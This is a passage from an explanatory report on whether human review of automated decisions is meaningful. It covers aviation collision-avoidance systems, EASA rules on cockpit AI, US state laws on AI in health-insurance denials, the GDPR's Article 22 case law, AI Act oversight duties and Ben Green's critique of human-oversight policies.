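| When it stops | Once the aircraft are clear of each other | Once the ground is no longer a threat | It could repeat as long as the reading was wrong |
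| What pilots knew | Trained to use it | Trained to use it and override it | Nothing before the first crash |

Lack of time is a reason to let software act first, but also to demand better evidence, because a person has just as little time to discover that the software is wrong. Redundant sensors help, although TCAS still relies on the altitude that the other aircraft reports. The most important safeguard is probably to limit the harm a false alarm can cause. A crew has time to recover from an unnecessary climb at 36,000 feet, but may not have time to recover from repeated dives just after take-off.

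When several people are involved, they also need to know in advance whose instruction takes priority. At Überlingen, each crew followed an instruction that would have worked if everyone had followed the same source.

### Fewer pilots and more AI in Europe

Manufacturers have asked whether better automation could let one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, commissioned research on the idea. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (June 2025) reported the conclusion that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as having two pilots on duty. EASA was concerned about a pilot falling ill or drowsy, the grogginess of a colleague woken in an emergency, the loss of cross-checks, and toilet breaks.

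The Überlingen collision offers some evidence both for and against relying on more people to catch mistakes. The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls when the advisory came and responded correctly, while five people in the Tupolev's cockpit failed to correct a mistake. But a second controller in Zurich would probably have noticed the conflict in time.

EASA wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces pilots' workload and monitors their alertness, and to prove its benefits with two pilots first. Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* reports that the decision on reduced crews was originally due in 2027. American regulators have also become stricter about some much smaller aircraft. In September 2026 the FAA withdrew an authorisation that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance"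 with the earlier rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*).

EASA is writing separate rules for AI. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) distinguishes AI that only processes information (level 0), AI that assists a person (level 1), AI that takes decisions or actions under human oversight (level 2), and advanced automation with little or no human intervention in real time (level 3). Its first formal proposal, published in November 2025, covers AI that assists or cooperates with people. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will adapt the requirements to particular areas of aviation. In draft technical guidance released in June 2026, EASA also explores level 3, including operations where the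 responsible person is remote or absent.

EASA recognises that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether that person could realistically do what is expected of them when something goes wrong. For AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work, it proposes that formal qualification may be unnecessary if the outputs are fully and independently verified. This is reasonable if the verification is real, but it also gives companies a reason to appoint a nominal checker who has too little time to verify the outputs.

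## Health insurance claims that software may approve but only a clinician may deny

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval, called prior authorization, before a scan, an operation or a stay in a rehabilitation centre. An insurer makes an adverse determination when it denies, delays or reduces care that it judges not medically necessary. Insurers also review claims after treatment, when a refusal can leave the patient with the bill.

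Software handles a growing share of claims review, and at least a dozen states have passed laws since 2024 on how insurers may use it. Most of these laws let software approve a request but allow only a clinician to deny it. How much that protects patients depends on what the clinician must do before signing a denial. The two disputes that drew the most attention to the subject were about this question.

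### Cigna's signatures and UnitedHealth's predictions

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx flagged claims where the patient's diagnosis did not match the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed off on the denials in batches. Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, and that the denials did not prevent anyone from receiving care because the treatment had already taken place. In March 2025, a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit by Cigna members to proceed.

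The UnitedHealth dispute concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued the company. Both patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for people over 65. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarises the families' allegation that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used the program to deny coverage in violation of the patients' insurance agreements.

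UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum says the program is only a guide for planning care and does not make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. But the health news site STAT, citing internal documents, reported that managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the program projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Staff had almost no authority over the length of a stay if the goal applied to each patient, though if it applied to an average, they could extend one patient's stay by shortening another's.

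The complaint also alleges that patients won more than 90% of their appeals, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those patients may have had unusually strong cases, so their success rate does not establish how many of the other denials were wrong.

The case is still some way from a trial. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the breach-of-contract claims continue. These rest on plan documents that told members clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court may eventually have to decide whether people made those decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce all or some of the documents in six of seven disputed categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial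 Scheduling Order* (2026) then reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for deciding whether the suit can proceed as a class action. By August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence about premiums, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

### What each law reserves for a person

California already allowed only licensed professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) adds that software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care based on medical necessity. It also requires the professional to review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. The notice sent to the treating provider must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible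 for the denial.

Insurers can reasonably argue that the California law lets software approve claims. One sentence of the law reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a professional, which could be read to include approvals, but that sentence refers back to a provision that restricts only denials and modifications.

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since the end of June 2026, does not mention AI. It requires that before an insurer denies care as unnecessary, its medical director "individually review the denial", exercise "independent medical judgment" and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. An earlier version would have banned the use of AI to deny claims, according to an Arizona House of Representatives summary. Dropping the ban made the law broader in one respect, because it now applies equally to a simple matching program, a nurse's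 note or a contractor's advice. The phrase "review the denial" is less reassuring, since it implies that someone or something has already made a decision.

Nebraska, Iowa and Washington all bar AI from being the only ground for a denial, but they surround that rule with different duties.

- The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) provides that AI may not be the "sole basis" of a decision to deny, delay or modify care. A physician must make the adverse determination, or a professional in a similar field if the person requesting the care is not a physician.
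- The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* (2026) lets AI carry out the initial review but uses the same "sole basis" test for denials. From January 2027 the person who denies a physician's request must be a physician in the same or a similar specialty, and must sign a statement of specific reasons.
- The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) says that algorithms may "process and approve" requests but may not deny them "without human review". It also copies California's list of what the reviewer must consider, which makes it considerably stricter than its ban on AI as the "sole means" of denial would suggest.

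Texas has the most restrictive wording, but its meaning is uncertain. SB 815, passed in 2025, bars an insurer's reviewers from using an automated system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". The act's definition of such a system includes software that only suggests or recommends a conclusion. On a strict reading, a physician who adopts the software's recommendation has used it to make part of the decision.

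The bill's history supports a looser reading. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* as introduced used the weaker "sole basis" wording. A later draft of *S.B. No. 815* would have prohibited using software "in any way" to suggest, recommend or assist in making a denial. Legislators removed those words before the final vote, which suggests they did not want to ban recommendations altogether. A court could still decide that a recommendation is part of the decision. The European Union's highest court has faced that question with credit scores under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

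Other states passed laws in 2026, with wording that ranges from demanding to very loose. The Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) resembles Arizona's law, but exempts a reviewer who consults a specialist from the duty of independent judgment. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) requires that a denial receive "human review and approval" from a competent professional. Under the Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026), a professional who is competent to evaluate the AI's recommendation must make the decision. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026) requires only a review in which a clinician "participates", but also bars software from overriding that clinician's judgment. Alabama's law took effect in October 2026, and the other three take effect in January 2027.

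### One claim and two minutes

Suppose a 50-year-old woman with private insurance is recovering from a stroke. She has just begun to walk with help, and her doctor asks for 14 more days in a rehabilitation unit. The insurer's software compares her records with those of earlier patients, recommends denial and drafts the letter. The insurer's medical director, a physician in the right specialty, has two minutes to review the case. The director reads the software's summary and the doctor's request but doesn't open the 60-page medical record, then agrees with the recommendation and signs the letter.

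The table shows how each law would apply to that review if it were already in force. Courts have not settled most of these questions, so the answers are interpretations of the laws' text.

| State | What the review must include | Do the two minutes satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| California, Washington | Consideration of the request, the clinical history and individual circumstances | Probably not, because she never opened the history |
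| Arizona, Utah | Independent medical judgment, without relying solely on another source | Doubtful; it depends on whether she formed her own view |
| Nebraska | A physician's decision, with AI not the "sole basis" | Probably, because she also read the doctor's request |
| Iowa | The same, plus a matching specialty and signed, specific reasons | Probably, if her reasons are specific |
| Colorado | Review and approval by a competent professional, and a check of the plan's terms | Probably, if someone checks the terms |
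| Alabama | A decision by someone competent to evaluate the AI's recommendation | Probably |
| Georgia | A review in which a clinician "participates" | Probably |
| Texas | No automated system making the determination "wholly or partly" | Unclear, however long she takes |

A "sole basis" rule is easy to satisfy because almost anything the physician reads besides the recommendation can count as a second basis. California's list is harder to satisfy but easier to check, since an insurer's computer records which documents a reviewer opened and for how long. Under the Texas provision, unlike the others, spending more time on a review might not help the physician comply. On the strict reading, she would break the law by accepting the recommendation even if she had studied the record for an hour first. On the loose reading, the provision doesn't limit how quickly she may agree.

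These laws cover two of the conditions for meaningful review, the reviewer's information in some detail and the reviewer's power occasionally, but none of their provisions on AI sets a minimum time for review. Utah officials have drafted a definition of meaningful review, but it applies to prescription renewals, not insurance claims.

Batch signing like that reported at Cigna would be harder to defend under these laws than the two-minute review. Arizona's requirement to review each denial individually would rule it out, and so would California's list. Nebraska's and Iowa's AI provisions might not apply, because they cover only AI-based algorithms and Cigna says PxDx was not AI. That argument would not work in California or Georgia, whose laws also cover other software tools, or in Texas, whose law covers any algorithm that uses data to suggest a conclusion. Washington's limits on denial apply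 mainly to prior authorization, whereas Cigna's doctors were reviewing bills for care patients had already received.

### Why denials and approvals get different rules

Tina Orwall, the state senator who sponsored Washington's law, argues that only physicians should be able to deny care because they have taken an oath to do no harm (Washington Senate Democrats, *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law*, 2026). Colorado's legislators also wanted accountable clinicians to make denials, and declared that AI cannot comprehend trauma, grief or hope. But an oath does not help a patient whose file the physician never opens, and the same reasoning would apply to approvals.

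A better justification is that a wrong denial can keep a patient from recovering, while a wrong approval mostly wastes money. In an invented example, the care costs $2,000, and going without necessary care does harm worth $10,000. The software is wrong in 10% of its approvals and 10% of its denials. A physician charges $25 to review a case, corrects half of the software's mistakes, and wrongly reverses 5% of its correct decisions.

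| Per case reviewed | Software recommends denial | Software recommends approval |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit from mistakes corrected | $500 | $100 |
| Loss from correct answers reversed | $90 | $450 |
| Cost of the review | $25 | $25 |
| Net value | +$385 | −$375 |

The same physician is therefore valuable when she reviews denials but harmful when she reviews approvals. Her value also depends on her willingness to disagree. If she corrects only 2% of the wrong denials instead of half, the benefit falls from $500 to $20, which is less than her fee.

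An insurer that lets software approve an unnecessary operation makes a medical mistake as well as a financial one, because the operation can injure the patient. Insurers also recover the cost of wrong approvals through higher premiums, which may lead some people to give up their coverage. A state could reasonably require a person to review approvals of a few risky procedures, but these laws mostly treat every approval as harmless.

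### Delay, cost and recommended denials

A patient can lose treatment without a denial if the request waits too long for a decision. If software approves the easy requests at once and leaves the rest for a physician, the patients who wait may be mainly those with complicated conditions. California forbids software to delay care on grounds of medical necessity, and sending a request to the slower queue arguably does that. But if every request that software didn't approve counted as an unlawful delay, insurers could hardly use software to sort requests.

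Deadlines deal with the problem more directly. Washington gives insurers three calendar days, excluding holidays, to decide a complete standard request submitted electronically, and one day for an urgent one. Nebraska allows seven days for a standard request and 72 hours for an urgent one, and if the insurer misses the deadline, the care counts as authorised. But a firm deadline encourages an understaffed insurer to shorten its reviews, because a physician who is behind can avoid an automatic approval by signing the recommended denial.

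Careful review also costs money, though perhaps less than insurers fear. Spending two minutes on each of Cigna's 300,000 claims would have taken 10,000 hours rather than the actual 100, or about 30 doctors working full time for the two months. At $150 an hour, that adds $5 to each claim. Ten minutes would add $25, which might be more than the insurer saves by contesting a cheap blood test. The insurer would then do better to pay the claim, so a rule that made denying small claims unprofitable would benefit patients. According to an Arizona Legislature summary, the state's budget staff said they could not estimate the effect of Arizona's law in advance.

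The more serious weakness is that an insurer can keep a physician in charge of every denial and still control most outcomes through the software. It could set the software to approve only the most obvious requests and attach a recommended denial, with a finished letter, to all the others. Software trained on the insurer's past decisions would also repeat past mistakes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024) warned that AI can reinforce bias and hide it behind "the guise of mathematical neutrality". Automation bias makes a hurried physician, who never meets the patient, less likely to catch such mistakes.

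California, Washington and Colorado forbid the software to base a determination solely on data about groups, and they require periodic checks of its performance. In Nebraska, a company that reviews requests may not earn more by denying more, nor reward or punish its reviewers according to how many denials they issue. This rule is sensible, but it might not cover a goal like the one reported at UnitedHealth, which concerned how closely stays matched a prediction rather than the number of denials.

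Penalties may also be too small to change a large insurer's behaviour. In Alabama, an insurer can show compliance through an attestation by its own representative, who may rely on internal policies and outside vendors. The maximum fine is $5,000, and it applies only to violations frequent enough to amount to a general business practice. The state can also suspend or revoke the insurer's licence, which is a far more serious penalty, but regulators will probably be reluctant to do so.

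Instead of denying a claim, some insurers may save money by "downcoding" it, which means paying it as if the doctor had provided a cheaper service. Indiana now forbids insurers to downcode solely on the basis of AI without a professional's review of the medical record, as Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026) explain in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*. Unusually, the same law also forbids doctors and hospitals to use AI to submit claims that no person has reviewed. An Illinois law will require a person to make or review every downcoding decision from 2028, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026).

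### Federal rules and a federal experiment

State laws do not cover many of the patients they seem designed to protect. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, so the patients in the UnitedHealth case would have gained little from any of these laws. Federal law also exempts self-insured plans, in which the employer pays the claims itself, from most state insurance rules. Those plans cover more than half of American workers who get health insurance through their jobs.

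Federal rules for Medicare Advantage resemble the state laws. A physician or another professional with relevant expertise must review any denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it. Plans may use AI to assist, but Silverboard and colleagues note that the AI must take account of the patient's condition and the treating physician's recommendation. In 2024 guidance, the federal Medicare agency said that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending a patient's care. This guidance addresses the alleged use of nH Predict almost exactly, but a clinician who signs whatever the prediction implies can still record a second reason for ending care.

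In January 2026 the same agency began testing AI-assisted prior authorization in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required prior approval. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers selected services, including some skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and knee operations, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies review the requests, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse payment. Doctors and hospitals can resubmit a refused request as often as they like.

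The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work. This gives them a financial reason to recommend refusals, and Nebraska bans a closely related form of payment. The usual argument for approving generously is weaker here because the agency chose services that it considers prone to waste or fraud, some of which can also injure patients. Even so, a clinician whose employer profits from refusals needs more protection than a rule that only a clinician may sign them.

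The federal government has also tried to discourage states from regulating AI. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directed officials to identify laws they considered too burdensome and use some federal funding as leverage. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and at least nine states have since passed laws on insurers' use of software. These laws may be harder to displace than other state AI laws because the federal McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 generally leaves insurance regulation to the states unless Congress legislates specifically about insurance.

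### Denial and appeal rates

No evidence has emerged that any of these laws has changed how often insurers deny care or how often patients appeal, and most of the laws are too recent to judge. As a baseline, the health policy organisation KFF reports that Medicare Advantage plans denied 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests in 2023, or 6.4%. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those, or nearly 10% of all denials. The share of denials that were mistakes could be lower than that, because some reversals followed new information, or much higher, because most denials were never appealed.

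New state reporting rules should produce better figures. Utah will require insurers to publish their approvals, denials and the outcomes of appeals. Maryland insurers must now report adverse decisions every quarter and say whether AI or other software played a part, and the state's insurance commissioner can investigate a significant increase in those decisions. Washington insurers must report the percentage of denials made with the help of AI, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

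A fall in denials would not show that human review works, because an insurer might have set its software to approve more requests. The rate at which clinicians reject recommended denials would be more informative, but none of these reports would show it. A regulator could also have independent physicians decide a random sample of recommended denials without seeing the recommendation. If those physicians would approve 15% of the requests and the insurer's own reviewers approve 1%, the reviewers probably have little real authority, whatever the wording of the state's law.

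## Credit scores and the European test of a real human decision

A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that scores how likely people are to pay their debts. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

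Formally, that was true. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint, and she then went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU ruled that it is one if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

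### How a score became a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automated. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU considered the word broad enough to cover the calculation of a score. It assessed the score's effect by relying on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

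The bank had formal authority over the loan, but SCHUFA's score largely determined the outcome, and the CJEU attached the legal duties to that real authority. The court also had a practical reason for doing so. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

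Treating the score as the decision also means bank staff act too late to count as human involvement in that decision. A loan officer could spend an hour on OQ's file, but SCHUFA's scoring would still be an automated decision if the score determined the officer's answer.

However, a high refusal rate is imperfect evidence of that. Suppose a bank refuses 970 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. If officers who had not seen the scores would have refused 950 of the same people, the score changed little. If they would have refused only 600, the score led to 370 more refusals. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, so measuring the score's effect requires a comparison with officers who work without it.

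The CJEU did not declare SCHUFA's business illegal. Automated decisions are lawful if an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court saw only one possible basis for an exception, a German statute on credit scoring, and seriously doubted that the statute was compatible with EU law. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court. As MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out, the Wiesbaden court also still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in the decision to refuse OQ.

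### What Article 22 bars and allows

The CJEU reads Article 22 as a prohibition on solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. The prohibition applies whether or not anyone invokes it, although the article's wording, a right "not to be subject to" such decisions, might suggest that people have to object.

| When software may decide alone | Example | Protection for the person |
|---|---|---|
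| The decision is necessary for a contract with the person | An online lender that can show its loans depend on instant answers | The right to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision |
| EU or national law authorises it | A tax authority's checks for fraud | Safeguards in that law, which the CJEU says must include the same rights |
| The person explicitly consents | An applicant who chooses an automated answer | The same rights as for a contract |

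In all these cases the software makes the final decision, and a person gets involved only afterwards. This later review is weaker than meaningful review, which happens before the result takes effect, and it helps only people who ask for it. Many will not ask, just as most Medicare Advantage denials are not appealed.

Article 22 does not distinguish between favourable and unfavourable decisions, whereas most of the American insurance statutes require a person only for denials. It is also stricter about sensitive data, including health data, which software may use to decide alone only with suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A European screening programme that let software clear mammograms that no person had read would probably have to meet these conditions, since an all-clear can significantly affect a woman who has cancer.

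### The right to an explanation

A person can hardly contest a score without knowing what produced it. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, says the customer is entitled to an explanation that allows her to understand the decision and challenge it. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, so the duty to explain does not depend on large sums.

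The judgment requires an account of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Handing over a complex formula is not enough, but it may be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. For example, "You would have passed without the unpaid bill from March" is much more useful than a list of weights to a customer who never received that bill.

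A company that claims trade secrecy must disclose the information to a regulator or court, which then assesses what the customer should see, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains. The company can no longer withhold information from the customer just by citing trade secrets, as SCHUFA did with OQ.

These rights could still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also have let companies rely on the contract exception even where a person could make the decision. That matters to lenders because a bank with loan officers can hardly argue today that only software can assess an application.

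The change may not become law. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop it. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026. Talks with the European Parliament come next, so Article 22 is still in its original form.

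### When a reviewer is only symbolic

A company can also try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee review the software's output before a decision is made. Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers whom it accused of fraud, which cost them much of their income. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that there had been no personal contact. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the software's findings and that the decisions were therefore not solely automated.

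In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's argument about the reviews. It found that they were not much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Turner (2023), and treated the deactivations as solely automated. A lower court had accepted the same argument, so judges can evidently differ about what counts as a real review. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* concludes from the case that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. One of the four drivers did not succeed, having not sufficiently shown that Uber wrongly refused a request for information.

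European data protection authorities had taken a similar position in guidelines from 2018, in which they warned companies not to fabricate human involvement. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should be able to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. These conditions resemble California's list for insurance reviewers, but they come from guidance and case law, so a company may learn only in court that its reviews were inadequate.

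The Uber and SCHUFA rulings block different ways of avoiding Article 22. Uber's reviewers did too little for their involvement to count. In a case like OQ's, the loan officer's diligence does not matter if the score still determines the result. A company that wants to keep its decisions outside Article 22 therefore needs reviewers who examine the case properly and whose conclusions do not simply follow the score.

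### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems as well as individual decisions. It imposes duties on providers, which develop the systems or sell them under their own name, and on deployers, which use them. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The table lists the abilities in the European Commission's *Article 14*, with examples from a loan office.

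| The overseer must be able to | Example | What could get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice malfunctions | She knows that scores are less reliable for recent immigrants | The provider has published no error rates for that group |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Her training covers the habit of accepting scores too readily | She knows about the habit but keeps it |
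| Interpret the output correctly | She knows what share of people with a given score default | The figures come from a different economy |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She approves a loan despite a low score | Her manager questions every override |
| Interrupt the system safely | She halts scoring after a data fault | Nobody is available to process applications by hand |

These abilities cover the reviewer's information and power, but Article 14 does not mention time. An officer with 30 seconds per file may have all the abilities in the table but too little time to use them. The article also requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives providers considerable discretion.

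The clause on automation bias is unusual because legislators rarely write a psychological finding into a statute. But it requires only that people be aware of the bias, not that they resist it, and training in critical evaluation did not stop flawed AI recommendations from misleading the doctors in Pakistan. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act concentrates on providers, although the bias also depends on where and how people use the system. They add that it will be hard to prove that automation bias affected a given decision, because the right decision is often unknown.

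*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise concludes that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle such rules. One way around the problem is to plant known errors. A bank could mix 100 invented files into its officers' normal work, each with a low score based on someone else's debt. If the officers catch 30, their true detection rate is probably between about 21% and 40%.

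The bank would also need to know how often officers reverse scores that are right. Suppose that 5% of real scores are wrong, and that officers correct 30% of those but reverse 2% of the others. In 1,000 cases, they would correct 15 errors and introduce 19, so their oversight would make the results slightly worse, even if every officer had passed a course on automation bias.

### Two people for a face match

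Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a station's cameras to a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

In an invented example, the cameras produce 100 false matches, and each checker wrongly confirms 20% of them. One checker would let 20 through. Two who work independently would let through only 4, but if the second simply trusts the first, the number stays near 20. The safeguard therefore depends on the two people checking separately. It also misses more true matches, because if each checker recognises 90% of them, two working independently would both confirm only 81%.

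The two-person rule has a broad exemption for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. A wrong match in these fields can lead to detention, so the rule may not apply where people need it most. Article 26 separately bars police who search recorded footage from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

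### What a deployer owes, and from when

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, though the text does not say so. A bank that uses a high-risk scoring system must also:

- follow the provider's instructions and, where it controls the input data, make sure the data are relevant and representative
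- monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a risk as the Act defines it, and report serious incidents
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
- tell applicants that it uses the system to make decisions about them or to assist in making them.

Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following existing financial rules on internal governance. The requirement to keep logs may be the most useful of these requirements, because a regulator could use the logs to check how long officers spent on each score and how often they departed from it, if the system records this information.

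None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment and employment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices.

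The amendment may weaken Articles 14 and 26 in practice, although it did not change their wording. Employers now have to support their staff's knowledge of AI but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where product laws protect people well enough to limit some of the Act's requirements, which may include Article 14.

The exemption for older systems is a larger gap. These rules cover a system already in use before the deadline only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A bank could therefore keep a 2026 scoring system for years without the oversight that a newer and perhaps more accurate one would require. The GDPR still applies to both, since the AI Act leaves data protection law intact.

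### The British reform

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, generally permits software alone to make significant decisions. The organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them give their views, have a human intervene and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, still face tighter restrictions, close to the old ones.

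The difference may be modest for a lender, because the EU's exceptions for contracts and consent already allow many automated credit decisions. It is greater for an organisation that can rely on neither exception. A British letting agency, for example, can let software reject tenants without showing that automation is necessary, if it has a lawful ground for using the data and offers the safeguards. Most of the protection then depends on rejected tenants knowing that they can complain and actually complaining.

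The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision results from profiling, which allows reasoning like that in the SCHUFA judgment. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so a future government could loosen or tighten the test without a new act.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, advises in its AI guidance that reviewers should weigh the recommendation, take other factors into account, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If they routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated. This is sensible because it makes the organisation produce evidence of real review, but it could also encourage reviewers to write a few sentences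 of justification for decisions they barely considered.

### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

European and British law both assume that a suitable person with suitable powers can oversee software. Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that call for such oversight. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep discretion, and others require meaningful human involvement.

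Green argues first that people cannot do what these policies expect. A ban on solely automated decisions encourages agencies to add a reviewer in name only. Giving officials discretion does not help if they override good advice and accept bad advice, as they often do in experiments. Requiring training or explanations is no better without evidence that they improve decisions, and that evidence is weak.

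His second argument is that the policies do harm by making flawed systems seem acceptable. An agency that could not defend an inaccurate or unfair algorithm on its merits can point to the official who has the final say. When something goes wrong, that official is easier to blame than the managers who bought the system or the company that built it. *State v. Loomis* fits this description fairly well, because the court had no evidence that judges could keep the risk score's influence within the limits the court set.

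Green would replace reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all. If it proposed human oversight as a safeguard, it would need evidence that people can provide that oversight. The public and its representatives would then review the justification and have to approve it before the agency could adopt the algorithm. The burden of proof would fall on the agency instead of on the person harmed.

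The evidence on overrides supports much of the first argument, but it is less consistent than Green's conclusion requires. For instance, London's breast-screening arbiters correctly rejected most of the software's false alarms, though they also dismissed many cancers. Green could answer that his proposal allows for this, since an agency with good results could present them.

A better reply is that institutional review measures a system's average performance, while some errors concern one person. A scoring system could be accurate enough to satisfy any review board and still attach a stranger's debt to OQ's file. If that happened to 1% of people in a database of a million, 10,000 people would have a false record. Approving the system in advance would not correct those records, so somebody has to hear each complaint and have the power to change the result.

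Hearing a complaint is also easier than the routine sign-off Green criticises, in which an officer approves a stream of mostly correct scores and has little reason to doubt any particular one. A complaint gives the officer a specific reason for doubt and often new information, such as a receipt, which is when a person's judgment is most likely to improve on the software's. So Green's argument is stronger against routine sign-off than against the right to human intervention in Article 22. But that right doesn't help people who never complain, and they need the kind of scrutiny Green proposes.

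Institutional oversight can become a formality too, since officials may approve a long technical file as quickly as a loan officer approves a score. Green also writes about public agencies, whereas a private lender has no electorate to consult. The nearest equivalent would be approval by a regulator, but the AI Act lets providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance. A financial regulator could partly implement Green's proposal by requiring a bank to test its loan officers with planted errors before it may cite those officers as a safeguard.

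## Prescription renewals that pass to software in stages

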